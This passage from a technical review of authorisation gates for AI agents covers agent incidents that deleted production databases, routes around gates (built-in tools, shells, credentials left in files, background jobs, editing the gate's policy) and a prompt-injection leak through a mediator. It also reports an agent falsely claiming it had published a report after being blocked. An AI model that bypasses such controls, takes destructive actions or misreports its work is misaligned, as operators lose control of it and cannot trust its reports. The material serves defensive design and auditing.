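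The antjanlaban case also suggests that people make this mistake without an agent. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them. Incident reports can't show whether that is true, because the news rarely covers engineers who delete the wrong volume by hand.

Early reports of an incident can go uncorrected for months. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reported that PocketOS had no easy way to recover, which appeared true at the time. But OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, still listed "significant data loss" in November. The entry is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher using such entries to count permanent losses would include data that Railway had restored in April. Leib's article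 for ABC News correctly reports the recovery but wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would make one company responsible for both the agent and the missing check.

The people and companies involved in an incident also have reasons to describe it in their own favor. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, Railway had a new safety feature to promote, and Amazon sells Kiro. An internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later group of outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it.

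Incident reports also don't show how many actions gates have stopped. If Railway had refused the agent's call, Crane would have seen an error message and had no reason to write a post. Suppose gates across many companies received 1,000 dangerous calls and blocked 990. The public record could contain up to ten failures and no successes, and a reader might conclude that gates don't work. The number of blocked calls has to come from the gates' own logs, which few companies publish, though OpenAI has given some figures for Codex.

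## Tests of whether every route to a resource is closed

An incident reveals a route only after an agent has taken it. In 2026 several researchers looked for routes in advance by listing the ways an agent could cause a given side effect and checking whether each one passes through the gate. The experiments with attackers and benchmark customers couldn't test for unguarded routes because their software sent every call to the gate.

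### Kinds of route

The simplest way around a gate is to use a tool built into the agent runtime. Runtimes often include tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. If a company adds a gated file tool but leaves the built-in one on, the model may use either. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports this happening in tests of two runtimes connected to an external gate. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool, and the gate received no request. Switching off the overlapping built-in tools prevents this.

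A shell is harder to control because the programs a command starts make their own requests, which don't pass through a gate on the shell tool. Operating system limits work better here because every program the command starts inherits them.

Any program that can reach a service and read a credential for it can call that service directly, which is how the agent at PocketOS deleted a database. Keeping such credentials off the agent's machine closes this route.

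An agent can also get something else to act for it. It might hand a task to a second agent with wider permissions, or write a file that a background job later reads and acts on. The request then runs with the job's permissions, so a search of the agent's own credentials won't reveal the route. The job needs its own gate and should treat whatever the agent wrote as untrusted.

An agent that can edit the gate's policy can make the gate allow an action it would otherwise block. A test that looks only for ways around the gate will miss this, because every call still passes through it. Kodathala keeps the policy in a database on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for it.

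An auditor can also start from effects instead of tools. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sorts them into seven families and gives each an entry point to the gate and a check for other ways in:

| Effect | What the gate should cover | Check for other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing, deleting, moving and generating files | Direct file functions and helper programs fail or go through the gate |
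| Shell | Commands that trusted code assembles | Raw command text from an untrusted source doesn't run |
| Network | The address, recipient and method of each request | Other client programs need the same permission |
| Code repository | Patches, branches and build settings | A patch can't run unchecked, or run again on another version of the code |
| Memory | Storing, retrieving and summarising notes | The gate refuses notes that are out of date or have no recorded origin |
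| Delegation | The receiving agent, its task and its permissions | Text that the agent passes on still counts as untrusted |
| Packages and builds | Dependencies, build workflows and install scripts | Install scripts and workflows need their own authorisation |

Someone who lists only tools could easily leave out memory, because saving a note doesn't look like a consequential action. But an agent might save "the manager approved refunds to this account" from a customer's email and read it back a week later as a fact. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the note stays marked as coming from an untrusted source, so it can't serve as an approval.

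Santos-Grueiro ran coding agents through 400 tasks and observed no unauthorised action getting past the gate. Santos-Grueiro points out that this result applies only to actions that reached the gate. If a helper program had changed a file directly, the gate would not have counted the change.

### Configuration, network and credentials

Kodathala describes three remedies for these routes and ranks them by strength. The weakest is a program that reads the runtime's configuration files and reports a failure if the gate is listed next to built-in tools for the shell, files or the web. It takes few resources to run, and Kodathala recommends running it routinely, not just at installation, because somebody may later switch a tool back on. But it checks only settings, not behaviour, so an add-on that provides file access under an unfamiliar name could pass.

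A stronger remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gate and give it no access to the host machine's files. The built-in web tool can still run, but its request to the payment provider fails. The restriction also covers unknown tools because it applies to the whole machine rather than to a list of tool names.

The strongest arrangement is credential custody, in which only the gate holds the credentials. The agent puts a placeholder such as `PAYMENT_KEY` in its call. The gate checks the call, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the call to the provider.

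With custody, a call that avoids the gate has no authority. If the agent sends the provider a correctly formed refund request over a network connection that nobody knew about, the provider refuses it because it lacks the key. The company has to find every copy of the key, which is usually easier than finding or confining every program that might send a request, as the other two remedies require. It can also issue a new key to the gate and cancel the old one, so that any forgotten copies in settings files and backups stop working.

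Giving the gate custody of the credentials works only if the gate sends the request itself. By default, Kodathala's gate only returns a decision and leaves the runtime to act, so the runtime needs a working credential. The agent must also be unable to create a new key, for example through an administration page where someone is still logged in. Custody doesn't protect anything that needs no credential, such as a local file or an internal service that trusts every machine on its network. It also makes the gate a more valuable target, since anyone who takes it over gets all the keys.

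Kodathala's tests mostly concern the gate's decisions. Fifteen models faced eight attack scenarios, and without the gate, the models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gate on, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool. Kodathala concedes that a policy that denies a tool will obviously block it, but says the result shows that the outcome no longer depends on the model. On a set of banking tasks, a list of approved payees blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, along with one legitimate payment to a new payee. In a test over a live connection, the gate blocked all four dangerous calls.

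There is less evidence about whether every route is closed. The configuration check correctly passed one locked-down set-up and failed one with overlapping tools. Kodathala reports no end-to-end attempt to bypass the network restriction or the credential store, so the case for these two stronger remedies rests on their design.

### The no-bypass condition

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a condition that an auditor can test for each protected action. They draw a graph of everything the agent can use, including tools, the programs those tools can start, and the places where they store files. An action *a* qualifies for blocking in advance only if the graph contains no path *p* for which all three of these hold:

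Reachable(*p*) and EquivalentEffect(*p*, *a*) and AvoidsAuthorisation(*p*, *a*).

The condition is about effects, so a path can count as a bypass even if no tool on it has "refund" in its name.

For example, a shop's agent has a gated `issue_refund` tool, a shell and a tool for writing files. A settings file on the same machine contains a payment key. Each night a payout job, which runs under a separate account with its own key, pays every refund listed in a shared pending-refunds file. The protected effect is money leaving the shop's account.

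| Path from the agent | Reachable | Moves money | Avoids authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` → gate → provider | yes | yes | no |
| shell → order database | yes | no | yes |
| shell → key in settings file → provider | yes | yes | yes |
| file tool → pending refunds → payout job → provider | yes | yes | yes |
| shell → pending refunds → payout job → provider | yes | yes | yes |

Three paths have "yes" in every column, so refunds don't qualify. The shop can remove the path through the settings file by giving the gate a new key and cancelling the old one. If it then stops the file tool from changing pending refunds, the agent can still change them from the shell. A better fix is to make the payout job submit each refund to the gate, because both remaining paths run through that job. Every listed path that moves money then passes through the gate.

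Li and colleagues built a system on this principle and tried 1,628 test cases on the parts of it that they hoped would qualify.

| What the test tried | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting another program | 132 | 4 |
| Variations in file paths | 264 | 3 |
| An alternative path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
| A fallback path | 176 | 2 |
| Direct access, malformed requests, and tokens that were out of date or had the wrong scope | 880 | 0 |

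The overall rate of 11 in 1,628, or 0.7%, depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include, so it isn't an attacker's chance of success. Another thousand direct-access attempts would probably have lowered the rate without closing any path. The breakdown by kind of case is more useful, because it suggests that auditors should focus on subprocesses and indirect paths.

Li and colleagues count individual requirements, such as producing a file in the right format, but don't report how many surfaces (parts of the system through which an agent can act) passed the audit. Of 250 requirements that the system enforced on a benchmark of 87 tasks, 110 (44%) were on surfaces that passed, so the system could block a violation before it happened. For the other 140, the agent acts in isolation and a trusted program inspects the result before the system accepts it. Where a surface doesn't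 pass and its effects can't be isolated and observed, Li and colleagues don't claim that the system enforces anything.

Inspecting the result afterwards works for a spreadsheet, which the agent can redo, but not for a payment. Li and colleagues also report that no bypass remained on the surfaces that qualified. This is expected, because they had excluded every path or surface with an unresolved bypass. New bypass attempts on the remaining surfaces would be stronger evidence.

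### Confinement by the operating system

SoundGate depends on a wrapper around each tool, so a tool without one acts without permission. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. For stronger protection, Khan used the kernel, the core of the operating system, to restrict network access in two ways.

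One method runs the tools in a network namespace, a private network environment where they can reach only the gate. Khan repeated the SoundGate tests on the five Python frameworks under this restriction. SoundGate still blocked the violations it had blocked before, and an unwrapped tool that tried to connect to the outside got an error. The other method leaves the network as it is and attaches small programs to the kernel, using a Linux feature called eBPF. These programs check each attempt to connect or send data and refuse any address except the gate's. Khan tested connections and single messages over both IPv4 and IPv6, and the kernel allowed only those going to the gate.

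If a developer forgets a wrapper, either method of confinement makes the tool fail on its first request, so the developer has a broken feature to fix. Without confinement, the tool's refund would bypass the gate and nobody would notice.

Both methods miss effects that don't use the tool's network connection. A tool can write a file that another program acts on, send a message to a program on the same machine, or share memory with one. In the shop example, an agent could add a line to the pending refunds without sending anything over the network, and the payout job, which runs outside the confined area, would then pay the refund.

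To close these channels, Khan added a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A test tool tried a file write, a local message and shared memory. The filter blocked all three, which had worked without it. Since many tools need to save files, Khan also tested a kernel feature that lets a tool write to only one folder. The shop would then have to make sure the payout job doesn't read from that folder.

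The framework tests used scripted agents with no live model. An agent that calls a hosted model needs a connection to that model, so a real deployment would have to confine the tools separately or open a second route out. The protection also depends on the kernel having no flaw that a tool can exploit.

### When a gate opens a path through a sandbox

A gate receives the file path an agent specifies and the full text of an outgoing message. A sandbox can determine which file that path leads to, but for a message it typically has only the destination. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found that each can catch actions the other misses. When an agent tried to write to a protected file through an alias, their gate missed it and the sandbox refused the write.

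Problems arose when legitimate work needed the network. In one task, a coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, while planted text told it to include a secret. A sandbox without network access stops the secret and also the report. To restore uploads, Singh and Srinivasa added a mediator, a program outside the sandbox that sends whatever the gate approves. An attack then went as follows:

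1. The agent proposes an upload that contains the secret.
2. The gate checks the destination, which is on the approved list, and allows the call.
3. The mediator sends the request from outside the sandbox.
4. The service receives the secret.

The sandbox would have blocked this request, but the gate's approval caused another program to carry it out over a connection the sandbox doesn't control.

Singh and Srinivasa ran a pilot and then a larger set of tasks. They counted a run as harmful if the agent disclosed the secret, contacted an unapproved service or changed a protected file.

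| Controls | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Legitimate runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Legitimate runs completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Gate | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with a mediator and a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

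So adding a gate and a mediator to the sandbox made the agent more useful and less safe. The content check looked for complete lines from sensitive files. It worked throughout the pilot, but in one task of the larger set the agent sent only part of a line, and the secret leaked in both runs. These results come from a small number of runs with one model. Each task ran twice, so the pilot's 14 attack runs cover only seven tasks.

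Another 80 runs used a published guard and sandbox instead of the researchers' own. With the sandbox alone, none of the 12 attack runs caused harm. With the guard and a mediator added, 2 of the 7 attack runs that could be scored were harmful. The other five couldn't be scored because the model acting as judge failed. The researchers had again added the mediator themselves, so the harm isn't a fault in either product.

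The obvious fix is to approve the content as well as the destination. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that permitted only a few exact messages. The rule stopped both attack runs, but it also stopped both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected form. After every refusal, the agent claimed it had published the report. A revised rule that accepted several forms of line break stopped two attacks and let two legitimate uploads through. This result is encouraging for fixed status messages, but nobody can list in advance every acceptable email to a customer.

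### Stopping the gate on purpose

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, proposes a test that an operator can run on a live installation. ZeroGate is a design in which a service approves an exact action early and a gate checks that approval just before the request goes out. The test has two parts:

1. Send a request directly to the destination from where the agent runs, using the agent's own credentials.
2. Stop the gate and see whether any other worker can still carry out the protected action.

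A shop could use one of the agent's credentials to try a one-cent refund to an account the shop owns. If the provider pays, the agent has authority it doesn't need and can issue refunds through any route that reaches the provider. A refusal shows only that this credential failed, so the tester should repeat the attempt with every credential the agent can read, including any in files unrelated to its work.

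Stopping the gate can reveal routes that use somebody else's authority. If refunds still reach the provider, something is paying them without the gate. In the earlier example, this would expose the payout job. The tester has to check the provider's records, since a stopped gate logs nothing, and exclude payments that the gate approved before it stopped. The test also shows whether the system fails open. If the ordinary retry code sends a request unchecked whenever the gate doesn't answer, anyone who can crash the gate can bypass it. Wang accepts that a company may want an emergency path, provided it has its own authentication, a limited scope and a record of each use.

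The test can miss a route that nothing uses while the gate is down, such as one used only by a monthly job. Wang therefore also asks operators to list the routes, including retries, alternative credentials, direct calls through a service's software library, shell subprocesses and background workers.

Many companies first run a gate in observation mode, where it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. This can reveal tools that aren't connected to the gate, but it can't show that the gate would prevent anything. Wang therefore wants the test done on the actual installation before anyone relies on the gate.

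Wang presents all this as guidance for deployment and reports no results from it. Wang also says the research version of ZeroGate wouldn't withstand a dishonest program that held its credentials.

### Checks at the agent and checks at the resource

Wang suggests making a gate unavoidable through either credential custody or a check at the destination. With a destination check, the destination accepts a request only with proof that the gate admitted that exact request, so a stolen key is not enough by itself. But the destination's owner has to build the check. A shop can add one to its own order system but not to its bank's, whereas custody works even with services the shop can't change.

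A check at the provider would cover every path in the refund graph that moves money, just as a check inside Railway would have covered every program that used its API. But such a check usually has less context than a gate near the agent, and it protects only one resource. If the shop also gives the agent access to a bank account, the agent can send the same 80 dollars by bank transfer. A service may also protect its interfaces differently, as Railway did with its website and API.

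For refunds, it makes sense to have checks both at the provider and at a gate near the agent. The provider could enforce simple limits, such as paying only the card that was charged and never more than the original price. The gate could decide whether the kettle was broken. An agent that got round the gate could still refund customers who didn't deserve it, but it couldn't send money to a stranger.

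No one has measured how much the gate's placement matters in practice. Kodathala argues for moving it off the agent's machine, but acknowledges not having compared this with defences that run beside the agent. On the banking tasks, the blocking came from a list of approved payees, which Kodathala expects would have worked wherever the gate ran.

### Routes nobody listed

Most of these tests check a list of routes, so they can't detect an open route that isn't on the list. The guarantee from Li and colleagues doesn't cover undeclared outside channels or effects they can't observe. Wang warns that finding no bypass doesn't prove there is none. Running more of the same tests doesn't help, because they never sample unlisted routes. A thousand attempts with no bypass put an upper limit on the failure rate of only the listed routes.

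This problem affects confinement and custody less, because the company lists the few exits and credentials it permits and blocks everything else. It can still get that shorter list wrong, for instance by forgetting a second key.

Wang also recommends comparing the destination's records with the gate's log. Suppose the provider paid 412 refunds in June and the gate allowed 409. Staff may have made two of the other three by hand, and the last may have come from a forgotten script. This comparison can find routes that nobody had listed, but only after something has used them. It works well for money, which both sides count, but badly for a copied customer list, because copying may leave no record that the shop can check.

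The graph also goes out of date whenever someone installs a tool or widens a permission. An auditor has to decide which effects count as equivalent, and one who looks only for refunds will miss the gift cards in the earlier example.

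## Which actions are worth the cost of a check

A company whose agents cannot bypass its gate still has to decide which actions to check, and how. Checks take time, and every gate sometimes stops an action it should have allowed. For some actions, these delays and mistaken blocks do more harm than the check prevents.

### When a check pays

For one kind of action, let

- *q* be the share of proposed actions that are forbidden,
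- *d* the share of those that the check catches,
- *L* the loss from a forbidden action that runs, counting only what nobody can undo,
- *c* the cost of one check,
- *f* the false-block rate, and
- *B* the cost of one false block.

Without a check, the company loses *q* × *L* per action on average. With one, it still loses *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L* to missed violations, and it pays *c* for every check and *B* for every false block. The check pays if the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

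*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B*.

Violations that bypass the gate lower *d*. If a gate catches 90% of the forbidden deletions it receives, but half of all forbidden deletions never reach it, *d* is only 0.45.

### Deleting a volume, editing a file

Suppose an agent sometimes proposes to delete a production volume, and one proposal in 10,000 is wrong. The loss is 500,000 dollars. A person checks each deletion for 2 dollars, which buys two minutes of someone who costs 60 dollars an hour. The reviewer catches 90% of the wrong deletions and stops 1% of the right ones, at 20 dollars each. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The check prevents

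0.0001 × 0.9 × 500,000 = 45 dollars

of loss per deletion and costs 2 + 0.9999 × 0.01 × 20, or about 2.20 dollars.

The real *q* is unknown and can't be estimated from incident reports, but a company can calculate the *q* at which the check breaks even. With the other numbers fixed, that is about one wrong deletion in 205,000, and the company can ask whether its agent is more reliable than that. Even with a much worse reviewer, with *d* at 0.05, the check prevents 2.50 dollars of loss and just covers its cost. It would also let through 95% of the wrong deletions, so a check that passes the condition may still be a poor one.

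Now suppose the agent edits a file under version control. One edit in 100 is wrong, but restoring the old version takes only a few minutes, so *L* is 5 dollars. The same reviewer prevents an average of 4.5 cents of loss per edit and costs about 2.20 dollars.

A fixed rule costs almost nothing to run, but its false blocks can cost more than it saves. If it catches as much as the reviewer and makes the same false blocks at 20 dollars each, those blocks cost about 20 cents per edit, more than four times what the rule saves. The rule is worth using if a false block costs little, for example because the agent reads the reason and finds another way without involving anyone. At the 1.2% false-block rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for their gate, a false block would have to cost less than about 3.80 dollars for the rule to save money.

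The condition uses averages, which suit a company that can absorb its losses. A small firm that would close if it lost its database should probably spend more on checks than the average loss justifies, as people do when they insure a house.

### Attackers and tired reviewers

Forbidden actions are more likely at some times than others. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is forbidden on an ordinary day. Human review of an 80-dollar refund then costs 2.20 dollars and prevents 7 cents of loss on average. If the agent reads a complaint containing a planted instruction, and this makes even one refund in ten forbidden, the review prevents 7.20 dollars of loss on average and is worth paying for. One in ten is a modest assumption, since GPT-4o proposed the planted refund in 95 of 100 runs of Khan's injection test.

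It makes sense to check more carefully after the agent has read untrusted text, which a gate can detect if it tracks where data came from. This saves the most checking for agents that usually read internal records. A support agent reads a stranger's message before almost every refund, so the rule would send nearly every refund to a person for review.

Attackers also lower *d*, because they look for the violations that a check is worst at catching. A catch rate measured on an agent's honest mistakes will therefore be higher than the rate during an attack. An attacker who can trigger harmless approval requests may be able to tire the reviewer before sending a harmful one.

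Reviewers also tire without an attacker. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% to 5%. Fifty prompts about file edits cost 100 dollars in reviewing time. If repetition caused this decline, those prompts also reduce the value of the next check on a volume deletion from 8.50 dollars to 2.50.

A second check can catch only what the first one missed. The testers in that study caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. If auto mode had blocked 89% of the wrong deletions, a reviewer who caught 5% of the rest would prevent another 28 cents of loss per deletion but still cost $2.20. A second reviewer with information the first check lacked, such as which customers use the volume, might do much better.

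### Measured costs

Fixed rules are fast in every published measurement, although the measurements cover different things.

| Gate | What the time covers | Typical time | Slow calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala | The decision alone | 0.006 to 0.030 ms | Not reported |
| Khan | Submission, automatic approval and release of one write | 1.1 ms | 3.3 ms at most |
| Yuan and colleagues | The whole interception, on a local installation | 8.3 ms | 1% took more than 23.1 ms |
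| *Before the Tool Call*, cloud version | The server's work, without the client's network trip | 53 ms | 1% took more than 71 to 77 ms |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local version | The whole check, including a new Python process | 174 ms | 1% took more than 358 ms |

The fastest figure is doubtful. Kodathala says in one place that it includes two encrypted database writes, which would take far longer if the disk had to confirm them. It more likely covers only the policy evaluation. Even the slowest figure is small compared with the model calls in Kodathala's tests, which took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

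To measure how SoundGate affects the time a whole job takes, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop conversations with the gate and 20 without. SoundGate released all 20 writes it received. The median conversation took 37.3 seconds with the gate and 37.9 without, a difference that can only be chance. Every approval was automatic, so these times include no waiting for a person.

SoundGate can also admit about 12,000 actions a second while saving each decision to disk before it replies, but this requires 128 clients submitting at once so that it can save many decisions in one disk write. A single client that waits for each reply gets 124 actions a second, at a median of 9.7 milliseconds each. The 1.1-millisecond figure presumably comes from the mode that keeps records only in memory, where a crash erases the list of payments already released. Saving to disk is slower but makes more sense for consequential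 actions, and 124 a second is still far more than one agent needs.

Setting up a gate may cost more than running it. Khan's Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, but Khan says the true cost of integration is finding every tool with side effects in a real codebase. If that work costs $20,000, it adds 2 cents per check over a million checks, or $20 per check over a thousand.

Much less is published about reviewers other than fixed rules. *Before the Tool Call* gives an unmeasured estimate of 50 to 200 milliseconds for a screening model. Kodathala paid between 0.04 and 0.95 cents per test case for the agents' own model calls. A reviewing model that read a similar amount of text would probably cost about the same, and one that read a long coding session would cost more.

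None of these four works measures how long a human review takes. Yuan and colleagues' gate pauses the agent completely and waits up to five minutes for the reviewer's answer. A five-minute wait would be about eight times as long as the median conversation in Khan's test, so the delay may matter more than the reviewer's wages.

False blocks also keep agents from completing their tasks. In Kodathala's tests without an attack, the list of approved payees blocked one legitimate payment, which lowered the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. Kodathala considers the gate a net loss for the model that had resisted every attack without it.

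### Delay, undo and spending caps

Some protections reduce *L* instead of catching more violations, as version control does for files. Khan likewise designs the gate for irreversible effects, not for those a later action can reverse.

A delay works if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, and assume that owners notice 95% of wrong deletions within that time. The average loss from a wrong deletion then falls from 500,000 dollars to 25,000. The human check would cost 2.20 dollars and prevent 2.25 dollars of loss, so it would barely pay for itself. The delay takes no reviewer time, and it covers every route to deletion if the storage provider enforces it.

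Delay can't help once information has left the company, so any delay on an email has to come before it is sent. An outbox that holds messages for ten minutes lets staff cancel one, but only if someone looks at the outbox.

A spending cap limits the loss even when every check fails. The example credential in *Before the Tool Call* allows 5,000 dollars per payment and 25,000 a day. But Uchibeke acknowledges that the first version of the gate evaluates each call separately; a draft of the next version adds running totals. A simpler cap is a separate account with 2,000 dollars in it. An attacker who bypasses the gate still can't take more than the balance, provided the account has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically.

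### Seven classes of action

The condition suggests a different arrangement for each common class of action. A company whose losses are unusual will get different answers.

| Class | Fitting verifier | When something else serves better |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Fixed rules on payee, amount and running total; a person for new payees and large sums | For small, frequent payments, an account with a capped balance |
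| Deletions | A fixed rule against deleting anything in use; a person for live data and backups | If the data can stay recoverable, a delay that callers can't skip |
| Permission changes | A person other than the requester for new rights; a fixed rule for removals | For short jobs, rights that expire by themselves |
| Publication and messages | Fixed rules on recipients, with a model to read the content; a person for mass mailings | If the message isn't urgent, a monitored outbox |
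| Production deployment | A fixed rule that tests and a colleague's review cover this exact version; a person for changes to stored data | If the old version can return intact, gradual release with automatic rollback |
| Reads of secrets | A fixed rule that denies by default | For keys, custody by the gate and frequent replacement |
| Routine edits | Fixed rules for a few protected files | For nearly everything else, version control |

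Permission changes and reads of secrets cause little loss by themselves; their *L* comes from what they make possible later. An administrator can withdraw a permission in seconds, but can't recall data that someone copied in the meantime. Granting and removing access also differ in *B*. If an agent is trying to remove an intruder's access, a false block could do more harm than the mistake the gate was meant to prevent. Removals therefore need only a light check, except where they could lock out the owner.

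Reads of personal data deserve a check even where reads of short-lived keys don't, because a company can revoke and replace a leaked key but not a customer's leaked medical history.

The harm from a bad message grows with the number of recipients. A clumsy reply to one customer calls for an apology, but the same text sent to 50,000 people may need a public correction. A fixed limit on the number of recipients is easy to apply and sends only the second message to a person for review.

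Engineers can usually reverse a deployment by restoring the old program, but if the new version deleted a column from the database, restoring the program does not bring back the data in that column. The human check belongs on the deletion.

In every class, a check adds little where the tool itself already refuses forbidden calls.

### How EU payment law divides payments

Lawmakers have faced the same choice for payments that people make. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the technical rules for strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, authentication must produce a code valid only for a specific amount and payee. An approval that contains a digest of the call gives the same protection.

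The European Commission's regulation lets payment providers skip authenticating the payer where the expected loss is low. The low-value exemption covers online payments of up to 30 euros, provided that the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication either total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. This second condition limits a series of small payments, which a per-payment limit alone would not do. For example, a provider that uses the total must authenticate the payer by the fifth 30-euro payment.

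A second exemption covers larger payments that the provider's own analysis classes as low-risk. The maximum amount depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the share of payment value lost to fraud. Multiplying the maximum amount by the fraud rate gives the average fraud loss on a payment of that size, if such payments are as risky as the provider's other payments.

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Average loss, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Average loss, credit transfers |
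|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

The permitted fraud rate falls as the amount rises, so *q* × *L* is never more than 15 cents, even on a payment of 500 euros. The exemption spares the customer an interruption, but the provider must still check each payment automatically for signs of fraud, such as unusual spending or a strange location.

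The regulation also lets payers keep a list of trusted payees. The payer authenticates when adding a name to the list, and later payments to that name can go through without authenticating again. The gate in Kodathala's banking test would have avoided the false block if it had likewise asked the account holder about the new payee instead of refusing the payment.

These rules have applied since September 2019, with amendments from 2022 and 2023, but their parent directive is about to change. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament plans to vote on a new Payment Services Regulation around 14 December 2026, and most of the package won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. Since October 2025, euro-area providers have had to offer a check on euro transfers that compares the payee's name with the account. The regulation will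 extend this check to all credit transfers. Running it in software costs almost nothing, so it is reasonable on small payments that don't justify interrupting the customer.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance by their biometric data, for example by comparing a face on a camera with a database. It bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A wrong match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, which no later correction fully undoes.

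If each reviewer independently catches half of the false matches, two catch three-quarters. The Act requires them to check separately, which matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may repeat it. Requiring two confirmations also nearly doubles the rate of false blocks. The Act allows for such drawbacks by exempting law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

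The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date for this group of systems is 2 December 2027, so there is no experience yet of how well the two-person rule works. The rule also governs what people do with a system's output, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that act by themselves.

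### Approvals for an agent's purchases

When an agent shops for a customer, the merchant and the bank need a way to know what the customer approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, carries this information in mandates, digitally signed records that others can verify.

If the customer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the customer signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. Changing the price later invalidates the signature. The EU similarly links a payment's authentication to its amount and payee, but the cart mandate also covers the goods.

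A customer who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for up to 200 dollars in total. The agent can buy without asking again if the purchase meets these conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, so they can apply stricter checks to unattended purchases.

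An intent mandate is a small policy with the weaknesses of any policy. If the customer forgets to exclude seats with a blocked view, the agent can buy them within the terms of the mandate. A maximum price is also a less precise authorisation than an exact amount to a named payee, and the EU's rules were written before agents could shop. The signature proves that the terms were signed with the customer's key, but not that the customer read them, so a wallet that requires a signature for every small purchase could train people to sign without reading.
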